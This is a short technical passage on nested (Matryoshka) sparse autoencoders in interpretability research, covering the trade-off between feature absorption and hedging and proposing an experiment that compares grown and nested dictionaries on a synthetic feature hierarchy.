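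*Feature Hedging* (2025) points out that nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging, the merging of features that tend to occur together. This happens because the first few latents amount to a very small autoencoder, and small autoencoders merge such features. Absorption and hedging distort a latent in opposite directions, so the paper adjusts the weight of each level in the loss until the two errors roughly cancel. In tests with ten seeds per setting, an intermediate weighting did better than both the standard and the ordinary Matryoshka autoencoder on some measures, including how well single latents predict a concept and how well removing latents affects one concept without affecting others.

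*HiPACE* (2026) derives a related difficulty mathematically. In its model, a parent feature accompanies each of several child features, so the average activation contains the parent's direction plus a little of each child's. The first latent therefore aligns with the parent alone only under an additional assumption. With four equally common children, each adding a component as long as the parent's, the average has a cosine of about 0.89 with the parent. If the parent were "animal", a latent aligned with this average would mostly represent "animal", but also slightly represent dog, cat, horse and cow.

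A dictionary that grew during training would have the same problem in its first stage, because it would also start small, but the small dictionary's loss would be dropped once more latents were added. The first latents could then lose the traces of their child features, or absorption could occur, where they stop firing when a child feature is present, as in a standard autoencoder. Training a grown dictionary and a nested one of the same final size on the artificial family tree would show which happens, because the true features there are known and both absorption and merging can be counted.
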